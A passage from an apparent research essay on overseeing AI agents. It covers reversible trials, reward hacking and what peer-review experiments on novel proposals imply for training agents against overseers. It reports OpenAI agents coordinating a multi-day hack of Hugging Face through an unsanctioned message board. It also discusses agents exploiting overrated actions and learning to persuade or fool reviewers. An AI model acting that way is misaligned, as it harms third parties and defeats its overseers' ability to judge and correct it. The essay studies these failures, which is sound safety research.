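But a simulator is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar actions. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, since the assistant's replies do not affect them. An agent that tries many actions can still drift towards those the simulator overrates, as language models drift towards outputs that a reward model overrates. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple query may not capture how a complicated process with many stages, such as a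 long research plan, will unfold.

### Small trials that can be undone

An overseer that doesn't trust its simulator could try the unfamiliar action in a small, reversible trial. Suppose that N has the same effect every time, that this effect is bad with probability 0.4, and that a trial at a tenth of the scale has a tenth of the effect. The trial averages −0.2, which is 0.7 less than the 0.5 from using F at the same scale. If it reveals every bad case, the overseer can then use N when it is good and F when it isn't, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 per use. That is 3 more than always using F, so on average the first later use more than makes up for the 0.7 lost in the trial.

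If the trial reveals only a fraction d of the bad cases, and the rest look good, the later average is 10d − 2. The trial beats always using F only if d is above 0.7. The overseer should therefore worry much more about the bad cases a trial could miss than about the loss from running it.

Some harm appears only later or on a larger scale. A ten-step trial of Camera Dropbox might show only a box sitting in front of the camera, which would look like a harmless detour. To reveal the hack, a trial has to last until the agent benefits from it, but a longer trial also gives the agent more time to do damage. Lindner suggests limiting the time an agent acts between scores to the longest period in which it can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from, and the same limit would suit a trial.

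Developers can make longer trials safer by restricting what the agent may do. Farquhar and colleagues mention an AI that manages a data centre's workload within safe bounds, and a computer-using agent that cannot permanently delete files. They warn that such restrictions require people to know which actions are dangerous, and that in the real world there are usually many ways to reach the same result. People are least likely to know whether an action is dangerous when nobody has tried it before.

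If the overseer scores the agent directly on how the trial went, it is deferring to outcomes again, and training will favour actions that do well in trials. It is safer to have people examine the side effects and use what they learn to judge later proposals of the same kind. In the company example, they could go through the accounts of one small subsidiary that had used the new structure for a month, instead of looking only at its profits. Outcomes would still influence later approval, but only through the judgment of people who had checked how the profit was made.

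To reverse a mistake, people must also notice it, know how to fix it, be able to switch the agent off, and do all this before serious damage occurs. Farquhar and colleagues list these as assumptions behind the usual practice of correcting reward hacks as they appear. In January 2025 they considered that practice reasonable for the time being. They advised developers to improve monitoring first rather than train current systems with MONA, because the agents were still weak and people used them where little was at stake. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

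*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The hack makes the assumption of low stakes much harder to defend. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), so even a trial may not keep the damage small.

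## How expert reviewers score unfamiliar research proposals

Trying out an unfamiliar plan can be dangerous or expensive, so research funders usually judge proposals in advance. In peer review, other researchers score the proposals, so their scores are a foresight-based reward. Lindner expects experts to recognise good research ideas that they would not have had themselves, but experiments suggest that they often misjudge unfamiliar ones, sometimes too harshly and sometimes too generously.

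### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system and received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members as reviewers, some from this field and others from elsewhere in medicine, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact on disease care, patients or research from 1 to 10, and the average score was 5.7.

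A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 22 of them are new, its novelty is a third. The researchers also measured each reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing its keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers.

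Reviewers scored the proposals furthest from their own work about one point higher than those closest to it, the opposite of default pessimism. Random assignment makes it unlikely that reviewers simply received better proposals outside their own area. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's problems, while outsiders see its merits more easily. An agent trained on such scores would have a reason to propose work its overseer knows little about.

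The choice of reviewers also affects the ranking. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores, instead of by the average score of all reviewers, moved them by about 32 places on average. A random order would move them by about 50.

The most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for the author's record, the topic and the format. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell, with most of the penalty on the most novel fifth. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, an earlier account of the experiment, estimates that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places among 150 proposals. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop.

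The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance, because the researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. The novelty estimate uses only 689 scores, about 14 for each of roughly 50 proposals. The unadjusted correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, which implies a difference of about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals. Most of the 2.7-point penalty therefore appears only after the adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues defend the estimate by showing that it stays between 2.7 and 3.1 points when they adjust for more characteristics.

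### When a lower score is correct

Even if reviewers do penalize novelty, they may be right to. Novel proposals may be worse on average, and Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A fair test would compare the outcomes of novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. If the novel ones turned out better, the reviewers scored them too low. But *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* points out that rejected experiments never run. Training has the same problem, because an agent stops taking the actions that its overseer marks down.

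The indirect evidence is mixed. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) cites a finding that papers with new combinations of sources receive more citations on average but are also more likely to receive few or none. But researchers tend to have less impact the further they move from their earlier work. At one British research council, interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win grants but tended to do better when they won them, as we would expect if reviewers held them to a higher standard.

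In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 grant periods funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant had led to extreme successes or failures and whether the researcher had moved away from earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants were renewed less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points depending on the measure. Among renewed grants, patents more often cited papers from the riskier ones, so the penalty may have been too large. However, reviewers deciding on a renewal can see the results of the first grant, so their scores are only partly forecasts.

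More novel research had higher renewal rates in these data. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that research can be novel without being risky, and vice versa. An overseer who marks down everything unfamiliar to avoid risk would therefore reject some safe proposals and still approve some risky but familiar ones.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the AI rated its ideas as more novel than the researchers'. In a later study by the same team, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas from the first study, regardless of how reviewers had scored them.

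For the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another group of 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10. The "effectiveness" scores given before the experiments were predictions of how well the method would perform.

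| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but those final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

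Chance may explain part of the fall. In the full earlier study, AI ideas led human ideas by 0.4 to 0.5 points on expected effectiveness. Among the ideas that researchers carried out, the lead was 1.2 points. If the extra lead was luck, then without it the AI ideas' effectiveness score would have fallen by about 1.1 points more than the human ideas' score, rather than the reported 1.8.

The early overall scores hardly predicted the later ones. The correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, although with 24 AI ideas the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. The early reviewers did not agree much with each other either. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66%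 and 72% for reviews of finished papers at two AI conferences.

The reviewers' comments suggest that they missed so much because, before the work was done, many scored an idea as if the method would succeed. One reviewer began a judgement with "Assuming the experiments are successful". Afterwards, reviewers considered the actual results and faults such as missing comparisons or high computing costs. Six AI ideas had also promised ambitious evaluations by human experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern after removing those ideas.

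How the AI system chose its ideas may also have contributed. It generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and used a language model to rank the developed proposals. The human writers each submitted one idea, which on average they placed in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system therefore selected its ideas for how good they looked on paper, and ideas selected this way are often worse than they look.

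### How a single score can hide opposite errors

Franzoni and Veugelers warn that a single score for impact mixes up how valuable a success would be with how likely it is. Suppose a safe project will certainly produce a result worth 6, and a long shot has a 5% chance of producing one worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. The long shot is worth 10 on average, so it is the better choice. But on a scale from 1 to 10, a result worth 200 can score only 10. A reviewer who averages over the possible scores gives the long shot 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45, and the funder rejects it. A reviewer who assumes success gives it a 10, but would also give a 10 to a project with a 1% chance of the same result, which is worth only 2 on average.

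The kind of error reviewers make may depend on how visible the risks are. In *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock comments on grant proposals, the risks mentioned in the comments predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. The first reviewers of the AI ideas had to think of the weaknesses themselves.

The forms also differed. The medical reviewers answered a single question about impact, whereas the reviewers of AI ideas gave separate scores for novelty, excitement and the idea overall. Their overall scores correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly with feasibility (0.10). Asking about novelty may have encouraged them to reward it. The stakes differed too, since success in the medical competition brought prizes of $2,500 and a better chance at $1 million in seed grants, while no research funding depended on the early reviews of the AI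 ideas.

The two experiments measured different kinds of novelty. Boudreau and colleagues counted new keyword combinations, whereas Si and colleagues asked reviewers how novel an idea seemed. The AI ideas' novelty score dropped by a point once reviewers could read the finished papers, so some of the apparent novelty came from how the proposals described the ideas. Reviewers could easily underrate work that departs from what they know and also overrate work that only sounds new.

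### What other funders do

Franzoni and Veugelers also review studies of European funders. The European Research Council, whose founders wanted it to support risky research, was less likely to fund applicants who had published highly novel papers. Young applicants who were rejected then did less novel work, perhaps to improve their chances next time. Low scores in training can similarly push an AI towards imitation.

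Individual reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, unlike those at the medical school, gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores over a ten-year period. But after panels discussed the proposals, novel ones were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score. The average success rate was 21.4%. An overseer made up of several people could therefore penalise novelty when it combines their opinions, even if none of them does so individually.

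### Remedies

One remedy is a golden ticket, which lets each panel member fund one proposal per round whatever the others think. Suppose each of ten members has a 10% chance of seeing why an unusual proposal would work, independently of the others. A majority will almost never see it, but at least one member will 65% of the time. A bad proposal that fools each member 5% of the time would also find a supporter 40% of the time, so the limit of one ticket each is important.

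The researchers who studied Novo Nordisk found in simulations that golden tickets helped novel proposals. The tickets should help most if reviewers disagree more about novel proposals, but reviewers at the medical school disagreed no more about the most novel fifth of proposals than about the rest. At Novo Nordisk, tickets could also help by bypassing the panel discussion, where the penalty for novelty arose.

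The Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and others use partial lotteries, which choose at random among proposals that are tied or above a quality threshold. Simulations suggest that lotteries help in some cases. A lottery removes the panel's preferences from close decisions, but an underrated proposal still has to score well enough to enter the draw.

A funder can also let one person decide. From 1990 to 2006, programme directors at the US National Science Foundation could approve exploratory grants without outside reviews. An evaluation found the scheme highly successful at producing transformative science. But the directors used only a small part of the money available, so they took few risks despite having permission to do so.

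Separate programmes for risky research keep it from competing directly with safe proposals. The NIH has four such programmes, but they make up only about 0.15% of its external research budget. The European Research Council's record suggests that a mission to fund bold work is not enough to ensure that such work gets funded.

Separate ratings would address the single score's problem more directly. A reviewer could state the value of success, its probability and how confident they are in both estimates. The long shot would appear as a value of 200 with a 5% probability of success, and the funder could decide how much of its budget to risk on such projects. Franzoni and Veugelers support recording the possibility of a breakthrough separately, but they base this on reasoning about the scale, not on a trial.

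A funder that measured novelty independently of its reviewers could check whether they give novel proposals lower scores. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* tested automatic novelty measures against experts' ratings of nearly 38,000 publications. The funder would still need the results of the proposed research to know whether the lower scores were wrong.

### What carries over to training an agent

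Like these reviewers, human overseers probably won't reliably lower their scores when they know less, and they may score a plan as if it will work. The medical reviewers didn't disagree more about proposals that were novel or further from their own field, so penalizing disagreement would not have singled out the unfamiliar ones. Reward models that share an error can likewise agree on a bad answer.

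A language-model overseer may have different biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews of papers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews. Such an overseer might be less easily impressed by ideas that sound new, but it could also undervalue ones that are.

The main difference is that a medical reviewer scored 15 proposals, whereas training can try many thousands of actions against the same overseer. After allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers, the medical scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If we treat this as random error, the best-looking of 15 equally good proposals is overrated by about 3 points on average. The best-looking of 10,000 would be overrated by about 6.5 points, enough to push an average proposal past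 the top of the scale. Averaging 14 independent reviewers would reduce that 6.5-point error to about 1.7 points, but would not reduce any error the reviewers share. A trained agent can also learn to persuade its particular reviewers.

Search also changes how well the remedies work. With golden tickets, an agent would only have to find the overseer who is easiest to fool, and it could do so in every round of training. A lottery above a threshold might work better in training than it does in funding. Every action above the threshold would earn the same expected reward, so the agent would gain nothing by making an acceptable plan look brilliant. Like quantilization, this would limit how strongly training favours the best actions. But the agent could still learn to make bad plans score just above the threshold.

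Si and colleagues' method of carrying out randomly chosen ideas could also be more practical for AI agents than for human researchers. Suppose the results of similar projects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a funder wants an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers underrate novel proposals by half a point. The funder would have to carry out about 140 novel and 140 conventional proposals with the same initial score. At 100 hours each, these would take researchers 28,000 hours. If an agent could run each project in an hour of computing time, an overseer could repeat the test regularly and correct its own scores, provided that the projects were safe to run and someone could tell whether they had worked.
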